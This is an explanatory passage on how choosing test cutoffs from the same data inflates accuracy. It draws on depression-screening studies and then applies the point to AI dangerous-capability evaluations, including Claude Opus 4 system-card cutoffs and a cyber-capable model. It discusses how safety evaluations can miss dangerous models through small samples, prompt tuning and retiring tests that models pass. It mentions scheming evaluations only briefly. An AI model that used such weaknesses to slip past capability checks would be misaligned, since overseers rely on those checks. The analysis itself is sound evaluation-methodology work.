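Simulated scores may be too tidy, since real questionnaires give whole numbers that often bunch up at one end. Two overlapping research teams avoided this problem by treating a very large set of real patients as the whole population and repeatedly drawing small "studies" from it. They knew the true answer for the full set, so they could see how far each small study's result was from it.

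In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) did this with data from 13,255 people who had filled in the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire used during pregnancy and after birth. The cutoff with the highest J over the full dataset was 11. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) did the same with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression test. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. The best cutoff was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

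Both teams drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes. The table gives the average amount by which sensitivity in the sample exceeded the sensitivity of the best cutoff in the full dataset, in percentage points:

| People per sample | Edinburgh scale, cutoff chosen in the sample | PHQ-9, cutoff chosen in the sample | PHQ-9, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
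| 500 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The exaggeration almost vanishes in the last column, which uses the same samples of the same people but a cutoff that wasn't chosen from those samples. So the small samples alone don't explain it.

The chosen cutoffs varied widely. In PHQ-9 samples of 100 people, they ranged from 2 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 27, and only 17% of samples gave a cutoff of 8. Even in samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11. Cutoffs for the Edinburgh scale varied a little less, from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. For that scale, 71% of the largest samples gave the right cutoff.

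If anything, the table understates the optimism, which is how much better a chosen cutoff looks in its own sample than it would do on new people. The table instead compares each sample's result with the best cutoff in the full dataset, and chosen cutoffs do worse than that one on average. For PHQ-9 samples of 100, the apparent J was 0.07 higher than the best cutoff's true J, so the optimism must have been larger than 0.07.

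Samples this small are normal. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, in which the median study had 194 participants and only about 20 people with depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended using their own cutoff for similar patients. Such differences can arise even when the patients are alike, since the best cutoffs in the resampled studies varied just as widely even though they all drew on the same population. Researchers often attribute the differences to unusual patients, which could be true in a particular case, but larger pooled analyses of the original patients found no substantial differences in accuracy between types of participant.

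Researchers in other fields do this too. *Determining the elastography strain ratio cut off value* reviews an ultrasound method that uses stiffness to tell cancerous breast lumps from harmless ones. It found that 62 of 65 studies took their cutoff from their own ROC curve, using Youden's index. One study used the manufacturer's cutoff, and two were unclear about where theirs came from.

Optimism can also distort a review that combines many studies, because researchers tend to publish accuracy only for the cutoffs that did well in their own sample. If the depressed patients in one study happen to score high, a high cutoff will work well and the researchers will report its sensitivity. If the depressed patients in another study happen to score low, the researchers will report a low cutoff and leave out the high one, which did badly. A reviewer who averages the published figures will overestimate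 sensitivity at high cutoffs and underestimate it at low ones. Levis and colleagues say earlier work found this pattern, and they want researchers to report results for every cutoff.

Data-driven cutoffs can still be useful when data are plentiful. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of two mental-health questionnaires, used three quarters of its data to choose cutoffs and the remaining quarter to check them. Sensitivity and specificity were as likely to rise as to fall in that last quarter. The cutoffs hardly changed when the researchers left it out, which suggests that the sample was large enough to give stable cutoffs.

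### Why sensitivity suffers more than specificity

In the PHQ-9 samples, nearly all the exaggeration was in sensitivity. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value at every sample size. For the Edinburgh scale, specificity was about one point too low.

Sensitivity was overestimated more than specificity mainly because there were far fewer positive cases. A sample of 100 contained about 10 people with depression and 90 without. Moving one person across the cutoff changes sensitivity by about 10 points if they have depression, but changes specificity by only about 1 point if they don't. At a cutoff of 8, the typical chance error was about 13 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. Variances are the squares of these errors, so about nine tenths of the random variation in J came from sensitivity. Maximising J favours cutoffs where chance error raises the total, and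 most of that error was in sensitivity. The bias at this sample size was 6.4 points for sensitivity and 0.6 for specificity, close to the split this reasoning predicts. The close match is partly luck, because in some of the larger samples specificity moved slightly the other way.

Levis and colleagues add that people with depression had scores spread widely and evenly around 13, while most people without it scored near the bottom, with a long tail of higher scores. They think choosing a cutoff from the data can therefore make sensitivity look much higher while lowering specificity only slightly.

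If few positive cases are the main cause, the imbalance should reverse when there are fewer negative cases than positive ones. It did reverse in the simulation by Cilluffo and colleagues, where each sample had about 30 positive and 20 negative cases and the two curves had the same shape. On average, sensitivity was 3 points higher in the sample than on new cases, and specificity was 6 points higher.

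This is a problem for a test meant to rule out a rare danger. Such a test depends on sensitivity, and when there are few positive cases, optimistic bias inflates sensitivity more than any other figure.

### Choosing by hand

The argument about favourable errors applies whenever the scores influence the choice of cutoff, even if the researcher never ran a formula. A person who looks at ten scores and puts the cutoff in the gap between the two groups is doing roughly what Youden's index does.

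Someone who picks a cutoff by eye and considers only round numbers, such as 50, 60 and 70, has fewer chances to find a lucky one than a formula applied to every score, so the result should be less optimistic. But the search leaves no record, so nobody else knows which cutoffs that person considered. *Dichotomization*, a paper on splitting continuous measurements into two categories, describes a version of this problem in epidemiology, where researchers try a few reasonable cutoffs and report the one that best fits their original hypothesis. Each of those cutoffs may be defensible, but a reader who sees only the reported one can't correct for the others.

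Researchers also tend to adjust the scores and the set of cases, not just the cutoff. In the ten-case example, the negative case that scored 5 is the only error at a cutoff of 4. A researcher might recheck it, decide the scoring was too generous and lower it to 3. Or the researcher might decide that the cases scoring 4 and 5 are both ambiguous and leave them out, in which case the remaining eight separate perfectly. Either decision could be right, but researchers rarely recheck cases that already came out as they hoped, so nearly all the corrections improve the result.

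Exclusions may have made bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg look much more accurate than it is. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter, compares three studies of the test. Two of them, with 146 patients between them, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Both recruited whichever patients were convenient and may have left out unclear scans. The third took 183 patients in the order they came and required the operator to call every scan positive or negative. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. The chapter says only that exclusions could explain the difference, which seems right, since the operators' skill might also have differed.

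With AI models, people can also try several prompts and scoring rules and publish the version that does best, which can make a test look too good even if the cutoff never changes. Suppose a test with a fixed cutoff catches 80% of dangerous models. It then has a 33% chance of catching all five in a sample of five. Now suppose a researcher tries two prompts and three scoring rules, which makes six versions of the test that each catch 80%. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version catches all five would be 91%. Because the versions are tested on the same five models, their errors overlap, and the real chance is somewhere between 33% and 91%.

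Evaluators should still improve their prompts, because a capability test is supposed to bring out the best a model can do, and that takes trial and error. Accuracy looks too good when a researcher chooses prompts by how well they separate models whose answers the researcher already knows, and then reports accuracy on those same models.

Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, finds that medical researchers often choose and test a cutoff on the same data but seldom acknowledge the resulting bias. Reviewers who grade studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias in research on medical tests, frequently assume that if a study states a cutoff, the researchers fixed it beforehand, so readers can't rely on reviewers to notice the problem.

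### Cutoffs chosen for outside reasons

A developer's cutoff avoids this optimistic bias if it was chosen independently of the scores. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a reporting guide for research on dental tests, says a prespecified cutoff can legitimately come from earlier studies, existing clinical practice, clinical guidelines or the maker of the device. A developer could use the score that human experts get on the same questions. In the PHQ-9 samples, the bias disappeared when the cutoff was fixed at 8.

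A cutoff is independent of the results only if the developer would have kept it had the results been poor. Developers can usually justify several different cutoffs without referring to the data, such as the average expert's score, the best expert's score, or a round figure like 80%. If the developer looks at the scores and then decides that the average expert is the proper comparison, the choice is post hoc even though the justification doesn't refer to the scores. The only convincing evidence that a cutoff wasn't chosen this way is a dated record of it from before the test.

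A very precise cutoff can be a sign that it was chosen after seeing the data. *Prognostic nutritional index and inflammatory indices as predictors of perioperative infection*, a commentary on a study of patients with the hormonal disorder Cushing's syndrome, criticises the study for using Youden's index to set cutoffs such as 51.4 and 745.5, and then using the same patients to estimate how strongly each one predicts infection. Nobody would derive a cutoff of 745.5 from general principles. The commentary still treats the direction of the results as informative, and only the exact cutoffs and the size of the effects as preliminary.

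A cutoff taken from outside the study can also be wrong. *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer*, a systematic review, found nine studies that picked their own best cutoff for the depression part of a hospital questionnaire, each using between 14 and 40 patients with major depression. Their cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11. Three studies used standard cutoffs of 8 or 11 instead, and reported sensitivities between 7% and 50%. Those are very poor results for a screening test, but they weren't inflated by choosing the cutoff on the same patients, and a hospital is better off knowing them. Even the PHQ-9, which has been studied in tens of thousands of patients, has no single right cutoff. An earlier analysis of the same pooled data found that the best cutoff was 10 when the reference standard was a semistructured interview, which Levis and colleagues treat as the gold standard, and 8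 when it was a fully scripted interview that lay people can carry out.

Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. With the cutoff fixed at 8, the PHQ-9 samples gave the right sensitivity on average, but a sample of 100 included only ten or so depressed people, so a single study's estimate would still typically be about 13 percentage points too high or too low.

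## Correcting the estimate when data are few

Several methods reduce the bias from choosing a cutoff on a small sample, but substantially reducing the imprecision requires more cases.

### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Setting the cutoff in advance avoids the bias and leaves every case available for measuring accuracy, but the researcher needs a basis for choosing it. When a test is new, there may be little information to base that choice on, as Leeflang (2008) points out in *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2008 simulations described earlier. A developer testing for a capability that no model has yet shown faces this problem.

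Other people also need proof that the cutoff was chosen before the results were known. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe software that checks genome-editing plans written by AI agents for hazards. They kept their criteria in files labelled as locked before the results, and published digital fingerprints of those files. They admit that this doesn't prove much. The label is part of the file it is meant to authenticate, and a matching fingerprint shows that the criteria are the ones reported, but not that anyone wrote them before seeing the results. Giving an outsider a copy before testing would prove that.

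### Holding some cases back

If no cutoff was set in advance, the obvious remedy is to choose one on some of the cases and measure its accuracy on the rest. In simulations by Cilluffo and colleagues, this gave the right answer on average, even with only 50 people. But holding back a third of the 50 left only about ten positive cases for testing, and the estimate of sensitivity typically varied by 15 percentage points from sample to sample. Fivefold cross-validation, which splits the sample into five parts and holds back each in turn, reduced this to 8 points because every case eventually served as a test case.

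Cilluffo and colleagues also split a real sample of 112 Italian children with asthma and allergies, 20 of whom had uncontrolled asthma. The questionnaire caught 10 of the 11 uncontrolled cases (91%) in the half they used to choose the cutoff and 7 of the 9 (78%) in the other half. One more detection in the second half would have closed most of the gap, so it is not clear evidence of optimism. Fivefold cross-validation on all 112 children gave 75%.

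A test sample also stops being independent once people act on its results. If a researcher sees a disappointing figure, tries another cutoff and measures again on the same sample, that sample has helped to choose the cutoff. A random split can't show whether the cutoff works on a different kind of case. To test that for AI models, researchers have to hold out a whole model family.

### Leaving out one case at a time

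Leave-one-out cross-validation applies the same idea to one case at a time. The researcher sets a case aside, chooses the cutoff using all the others, and checks whether that cutoff classifies the held-out case correctly. The researcher repeats this for every case and adds up the results.

In the ten-case example, the positive cases scored 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the negative cases scored 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5, and the researcher set the cutoff at the lowest positive score. If the case that scored 4 is left out, the cutoff rises to 6 and the test misses that case. If any other positive case is left out instead, the cutoff stays at 4 and the test catches that case. Sensitivity therefore falls from 100% to 80%. Specificity stays at 80%, because leaving out a negative case doesn't change the cutoff, and the negative case that scored 5 is still above it.

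This correction is realistic. The rule's expected sensitivity on a new case is 83% with five positive cases and 80% with four, the number that remain when one is left out. But with this rule, leave-one-out gives 80% for any five positive scores without ties, because only the lowest is missed when it is left out. The result depends only on the rule and the sample size, so it would be the same for a worthless test.

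Leave-one-out also evaluates the method of choosing a cutoff rather than the final cutoff. Suppose the researcher had instead maximised Youden's index (J), taking the lower cutoff in a tie. Leave-one-out would again give 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, but the chosen cutoff would be 4 in five of the ten rounds and 6 in the other five. The cutoff would depend on which single case was left out, which is itself a reason to be wary of it.

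### Resampling the cases

The bootstrap simulates new samples by drawing cases at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the old. On average, each new sample contains about 63% of the original cases. The researcher chooses a cutoff on the cases drawn, tests it on those left out, and repeats this a thousand times or more.

In their paper on *cutpointr*, a software package for choosing cutoffs, Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) apply this to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Of the 532 people who took it, 36 had attempted suicide. The best cutoff was 2, with a J of 0.75. Over 1,000 resamples, the median J was 0.76 on the cases drawn and 0.72 on those left out, so the optimism was modest. The cutoff was also fairly stable, at 2 in 777 of the resamples.

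This version of the bootstrap tends to be too pessimistic because it sets each cutoff from fewer distinct cases than the researcher has. In the ten-case example, we can resample the five positive scores and set the cutoff at the lowest score drawn. Averaged over all possible draws, the test then catches about 75% of the positives left out, compared with a true average of 83%. Another common version checks each resampled cutoff on the whole original sample and subtracts the average drop in accuracy from the apparent accuracy. It would give 92%, which is too high because most of those cases were also used to set the cutoff. These two standard corrections differ by 17 points on the same five cases, so neither is very reliable here.

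### Smoothing the curve or assuming its shape

The remaining remedies are meant to improve the choice of cutoff itself. A small sample's ROC curve is jagged, and J is usually highest at one of the points that stick out. Choosing the cutoff from a smooth curve fitted to the data reduces the influence of points that are high by chance.

A parametric method goes further by assuming the shape of the score distributions. If both groups follow bell curves, the researcher only needs to estimate two averages and two standard deviations to find the cutoff where J is highest. For the ten cases, this gives a cutoff of 4.7, with an estimated sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 90%. That cutoff misclassifies one of the five cases in each group, so both observed rates are 80%, and the higher estimates come from the assumed shape.

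In simulations by Thiele and Hirschfeld, when scores followed a bell curve, the method that assumes this shape located the best cutoff about as precisely with 30 cases as a direct search for the highest J did with 1,000. But it gave wrong cutoffs when the scores were skewed. Averaging the cutoffs from many bootstrap resamples was safer for small samples because it assumes no particular shape.

Leeflang found the same weakness in the 2008 simulations, which compared several remedies on samples of 20 positive and 20 negative cases. The table shows how far the median estimates were from the true values, in percentage points, across several distributions of scores:

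| Remedy | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 to +4 | −5 to −1 |
| Smoothed ROC curve | −2 to +3 | −4 to +3 |
| Assuming a gamma distribution, which can be skewed | −2 to +3 | +1 to +4 |
| Assuming bell curves when scores were skewed | −13 to −2 | +7 to +8 |

In one scenario where the scores followed bell curves, the bell-curve method's estimates were about one point too high, compared with six points for the uncorrected estimates. With skewed scores, the method was sometimes worse than no correction. Leeflang advises against it in general because one can rarely tell from a small sample whether the scores are skewed.

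Leeflang had no explanation for why leave-one-out understated specificity. It may be partly because the "true" values in these simulations are those of the best possible cutoff. A cutoff chosen on 40 cases works a little worse than that, so an accurate estimate should be lower. Rounding could also contribute, since specificity moves in steps of five points when there are 20 negative cases. Cilluffo and colleagues compared leave-one-out with the real accuracy of the chosen cutoffs and found almost no bias in samples of 50 or more, although they tried only bell-shaped scores. Leave-one-out and fivefold cross-validation therefore seem the best default when the cutoff has to be chosen from the data. Leeflang expected the bootstrap to do about as well as leave-one-out but did not test it.

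### The uncertainty that remains

Suppose a developer fixes a cutoff in advance and the test then catches all ten dangerous cases. Nothing has biased the result, but a test with a true sensitivity of 75% would also catch all ten about one time in eighteen.

A confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula, with p for the observed sensitivity and n for the number of positive cases, is:

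p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is 100%, the part after the ± is zero, so the formula implies that ten detections out of ten prove the test perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula's intervals are too narrow in small tests of AI models generally. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also did badly, and they also shrink to zero width at 100%, because resampling ten successes always gives ten successes.

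The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works directly from the chances of each result. For k detections out of n, the lower limit L and upper limit U satisfy:

chance of k or more detections if sensitivity is L = 2.5%

chance of k or fewer detections if sensitivity is U = 2.5%

For ten out of ten, the first line becomes L¹⁰ = 0.025, so L is 69% and the interval runs from 69% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower:

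(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 72% to 100% here. They consider the exact interval too wide, but for a rule-out test that seems the safer way to be wrong. The exact intervals for several sample sizes are:

| Positive cases | If the test catches all of them | If the test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 44% to 97% |
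| 20 | 83% to 100% | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 71% to 87% |

To push the lower limit up to 95%, a developer would need 72 positive cases without a single miss.

These intervals assume that the cutoff was fixed beforehand. An interval around an estimate that is too high will be centred in the wrong place, and Cilluffo and colleagues say that valid intervals aren't possible for accuracy measured on the cases used to choose the cutoff. However, the exact lower limit still holds if the researcher always sets the cutoff at the lowest positive score, because the same calculation gave the range of true sensitivities for that rule.

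Leeflang suggests having at least about 100 positive and 100 negative cases before deriving a cutoff from the data, but calls any definition of a small study rather arbitrary. Even with that many cases, 27% of the simulated studies overestimated accuracy by more than five points, compared with 60% when the total was 40. For smaller studies, Leeflang recommends plotting all the scores and the ROC curve, both raw and smoothed, without picking out the point with the highest J. A company testing a message filter can collect 100 cases of each kind fairly easily, but that number is much harder to reach when each case is a whole model. Messenger had only seven models of each kind.

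Cases also have to be independent to count in full. Ali and colleagues ran their software on 288 legitimate research plans and it refused none of them. If the plans are independent, the true refusal rate is below 1.03% with 95% confidence. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them used the same template with different gene names. Counting each template as one case raises the limit to 63%. Ali and colleagues publish both figures, and the right limit is presumably somewhere in between. Anyone who tests a model on hundreds of prompts generated from a few templates has the same problem.

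### Cutoffs set at a fixed false-positive rate

A company that can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless cases might take 200 such cases, rank their scores and set the cutoff at the tenth highest. The rate on those 200 is exactly 5% because the company chose the cutoff to produce it. The true rate at that cutoff depends on where the ten highest-scoring cases happened to fall. The standard error is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points, and the true rate will lie between 2.4% and 8.4% 19 times out of 20.

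If k negative cases score at or above the cutoff, the standard error of the estimated false-positive rate is roughly the target rate divided by √k. Getting it down to a tenth of the target takes about 100 such cases, which means 2,000 negatives in total for a 5% target and 10,000 for a 1% target.

In the BioFirewall paper, Ali and colleagues tested a classifier that flags toxin-like proteins, using 482 harmless stand-ins for toxins as positive cases and 362 ordinary proteins as negative ones. They wanted a false-positive rate of 1%, but 1% of 362 isn't a whole number, so they let four negatives score above the cutoff and reported the rate as 1.105%. If the 362 proteins were independent, the true rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2.4%. Some are related, so the uncertainty is larger.

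When the false-positive rate is uncertain, so is the sensitivity. In the earlier example of two bell curves, a cutoff with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would catch 23% of positive cases, while one with a rate of 2.4% would catch 51%. Ali and colleagues had this problem with a variant of their classifier designed to ignore a protein's overall chemical make-up. The variant caught 54% of the toxin stand-ins at the same false-positive rate, but when they resampled the data and reset the cutoff each time, the 95% interval for that figure ran from 2% to 91%. The variant's AUC was 0.985, with a much narrower interval of 0.973 to 0.993. They had enough data to show that the variant ranks proteins well, but too few negatives to show how well it works at a strict cutoff, and they claimed no advantage there.

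A smaller version of their test had 100 negatives, which they say is too few to establish a false-positive rate of 1%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 2.95%.

A company that has to keep its false-positive rate under a target can choose a more cautious cutoff. With 200 negatives and a limit of 5%, it should let only five of them reach the cutoff, which keeps the true rate below 5% at least 19 times out of 20. With 362 negatives and a limit of 1%, it would have to put the cutoff at the highest negative score. In both cases, the more cautious cutoff lowers sensitivity.

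### What reporting standards ask for

Medical reporting standards allow cutoffs chosen after seeing the data. Under the current version of STARD, set out in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*, researchers should define and justify every cutoff and say whether it was prespecified or exploratory. This includes cutoffs for the reference standard, which often determine who counts as a positive case. Researchers should also explain how they chose the sample size, give confidence intervals, and show either a table of test results against the reference standard or the distribution of scores.

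*The STARD-AI reporting guideline* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to medical tests that use AI. It revises four of the original items and adds 14, according to a checklist for *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. STARD-AI leaves the item on cutoffs unchanged. The guideline is for AI that diagnoses patients, but its rule on cutoffs would suit tests of AI models just as well.

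The QUADAS-2 checklist includes a question about whether a study's cutoff was prespecified. Its replacement, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now assess each accuracy estimate they select for bias in four areas, one of which is the test itself. This should help with cutoffs, because a single study may report one cutoff that the researchers fixed beforehand and another that they picked from the data.

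Reporting standards have a limited effect if researchers ignore them. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than a fifth explained their intended sample size or gave the table comparing test results with the reference standard. Without that table, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval.

Like Levis and colleagues, Arredondo Montero wants researchers to report accuracy at every cutoff, which goes beyond STARD. A later user who considers misses 100 times as bad as false alarms can then choose a different cutoff from one who considers them equally bad. Someone who fixed a cutoff elsewhere can also look up how it performs on the new data. In the ten-case example, a reader who had already settled on 5 would find a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the choice of cutoff would not have biased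 either figure. But a reader who picks the best row from the same table reintroduces the bias. For a handful of AI models, full reporting takes almost no space, since a developer can print each model's score next to its true status.

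## How cutoffs for dangerous-capability tests are set

For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows each model's true status, because few or no models have clearly shown the capability. Developers therefore can't report that status alongside the model's score, and they lack positive cases to measure sensitivity on. Instead, they try to estimate what a dangerous model would score, using human experts, older models or imagined attacks as stand-ins.

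### Sensitivity without positive cases

Cyberattacks are now a partial exception, because evaluators have one positive case. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a test correctly flags Astra, the exact 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity, based on that single case, runs from 2.5% to 100%. The label is also OpenAI's own judgement, based partly on evaluations, so Astra's results on those evaluations aren't independent evidence that they can detect dangerous models.

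Bova and colleagues tried to reason about sensitivity in theory. Their mathematical model puts every dangerous capability on a single scale and gives the tests at each point u on the scale a detection rate, r(u). If a policy's threshold is at y\* and a system's true level is y, the chance that no test reveals the crossing is:

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

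When the rate is the same everywhere, the chance of a miss becomes exp(−r × (y − y\*)). Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the rate is 0.5. The tests would have an 8% chance of missing a system at level 10 and a 61% chance of missing one at level 6. Sensitivity therefore depends on how far past the threshold the dangerous models are, and the first one to cross will probably be only just past it.

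The chance of missing a dangerous system also depends on whether evaluators have built hard enough tests. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody had the resources to write tests for more dangerous systems, the chance of missing a system at level 10 rises from 8% to 41%. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between harder tests and tests close to what current models can do.

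All these figures depend on r, which Bova and colleagues admit is hard to infer from real evaluations. They looked at published results from Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and found mostly percentages of tasks completed or of responses that showed scheming. Those percentages describe only the models tested, so they don't show how often the same tests would catch a more dangerous model. Bova and colleagues also say the rate of misses may change as models improve. They want experiments to calibrate each test, but leave a full method to future work.

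### What stands in for a dangerous model

Cutoffs are often based on human experts' scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, argues in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that if a novice using a model does much worse than a PhD-level virologist on a key task, the model hasn't removed that barrier to making a weapon. The Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. Experts given less time or no internet access will also score lower, which lowers the cutoff.

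Developers often set the cutoff at the average expert's score, which is high for a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability. Experts certainly have the skill, but about half of them score below their average, so the test would wrongly rule them out. To identify 95% of experts, a developer would have to set the cutoff at a score that 95% of them reach.

Developers can set a cutoff with fewer resources by using the score of an older model they have already judged safe to release. If a new model scores lower, they can infer that it is safe too. This assumes that the first judgement was right, and any mistake in it carries over to every model compared with the older one. It also assumes that the benchmarks measure whatever makes a model dangerous. A new ability, such as guiding laboratory work from images, might not affect the scores.

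Every method uses expert judgement, and sometimes a cutoff is based on that alone. Specialists decide which steps in an attack are hardest, and a model that can't help with those steps counts as safe. This works only if they picked the right steps. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats but still helps an attacker in a way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that each fail on a different step.

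Finally, a developer can set a cutoff by working backwards from harm. Analysts estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much a model would improve their chances, then decide how much improvement would be too much. A cutoff set this way at least has a stated reason, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because the company has so little historical data.

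None of this determines how much risk is too much, and the Forum offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should at least decide on that point while designing the test, so that experts looking at the results can agree on whether a model has reached it. The Forum is more hesitant about writing plans down in advance, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. That is a good reason to let evaluators change a cutoff, as long as they keep a record of the old one.

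### Claude Opus 4 as a worked example

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gives many cutoffs next to the scores, most of them for rule-out tests. Anthropic also describes rule-in tests, which have higher bars because they are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. These usually involve trials with people. For weapons, Anthropic mainly wanted to determine whether either model needed the ASL-3 Standard, a set of stronger safeguards it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them.

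| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Hard software problems | More than 50% of 42 | 16.6 (40%) | 15.4 (37%) |
| Removing near-duplicate data | Success in 20% of trials | 15 of 46 (33%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Planning trial with volunteers | 2.8 times the control group's score | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

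On the knowledge questions, both models scored well below the cutoff of 27 out of 33 (82%). With so few questions, the exact 95% interval for a score of 17 is wide, from 34% to 69%, but even the top of it is below the cutoff. It is less clear what the cutoff means. If "expert performance" is the average of several experts, a typical expert would match or beat it on roughly half the questions, which is about what the models did. A score of 17 would then suggest a model about as good as an expert, and a score of 27 would suggest a much better one. Anthropic also warned that the human grading was unreliable.

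The virology test had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already beaten the experts' average, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. But Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 without ASL-3 safeguards, and it released Sonnet 4 without them too. Unless both decisions were mistakes, beating the experts' average is weak evidence that a model needs those safeguards.

### Forty-two problems, ten times each

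Anthropic wanted to measure the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It used the 42 software problems because they would take an engineer more than an hour, and averaged the results of ten runs. Although this makes 420 attempts, the sample size for measuring that broader ability is 42, the number of problems.

The uncertainty has two sources. Some problems are easier for the model than others, so a different set of 42 would give a different score. The model may also solve the same problem on one run and fail on the next. Write V₁ for the variance in the model's chance of success from problem to problem, and V₂ for the average variance from run to run on the same problem. Then:

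variance of the average score = V₁ / 42 + V₂ / (42 × number of runs)

More runs reduce only the second part. For a score of 40%, V₁ and V₂ add up to about 0.24, but the card doesn't show the size of each. If they are equal, the typical error is 7.5 percentage points with one run, 5.6 with ten and 5.3 with infinitely many. The 95% interval after ten runs would then be about 29% to 51%, which just includes the cutoff of 50%.

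If Opus 4 had the same chance of solving every problem, the 420 attempts would be independent and the interval would be 35% to 44%. If it always solved some problems and never solved the others, repeating them would add no information and the Wilson interval would be 26% to 55%. The average of 16.6 problems solved isn't a whole number, so the result on at least one problem must have varied between runs. But most of the variation is probably between problems, because hard software problems differ so much. Opus 4 was probably below the cutoff, though not as clearly as 420 attempts would suggest.

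### A test that Anthropic retired

In the data-deduplication task, the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A trial succeeded if the program reached an F1 score of 80%. Anthropic wanted to rule out the ability to do software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and set the cutoff at success in 20% of trials.

Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials (28%), with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 47%. This doesn't settle whether its true success rate is above the 20% cutoff, since a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would do at least this well about one time in five. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, with an interval of 19.5% to 48%, so its true rate is more likely to be above the cutoff, though this isn't quite certain.

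Here the uncertainty led to caution, because both models counted as positive. It would have been more dangerous if a model above the cutoff had appeared to be below it. A model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed five times or fewer in 29 trials, and so appear to be below the 20% cutoff, 23% of the time. A developer who wants the whole 95% interval to be below 20% could accept no more than one success in 29.

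More trials would give a more precise success rate for this one task but very little information about other software work. Similarly, more runs can't make up for having only 42 problems.

After these results, Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. A test is usually called saturated when models score too high for it to separate weaker from stronger ones, but models still failed this one about 70% of the time. Anthropic published the scores, and it was right that the test could no longer rule out the capability, because the result had changed from negative to positive. But if a developer keeps retiring tests that models pass and relying on those they still fail, every remaining result will be negative whatever the models can do.

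### Best attempts, averages and a zone in between

The planning trial was the closest Anthropic came to measuring the threat directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic estimated that a score at least five times the control group's would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable.

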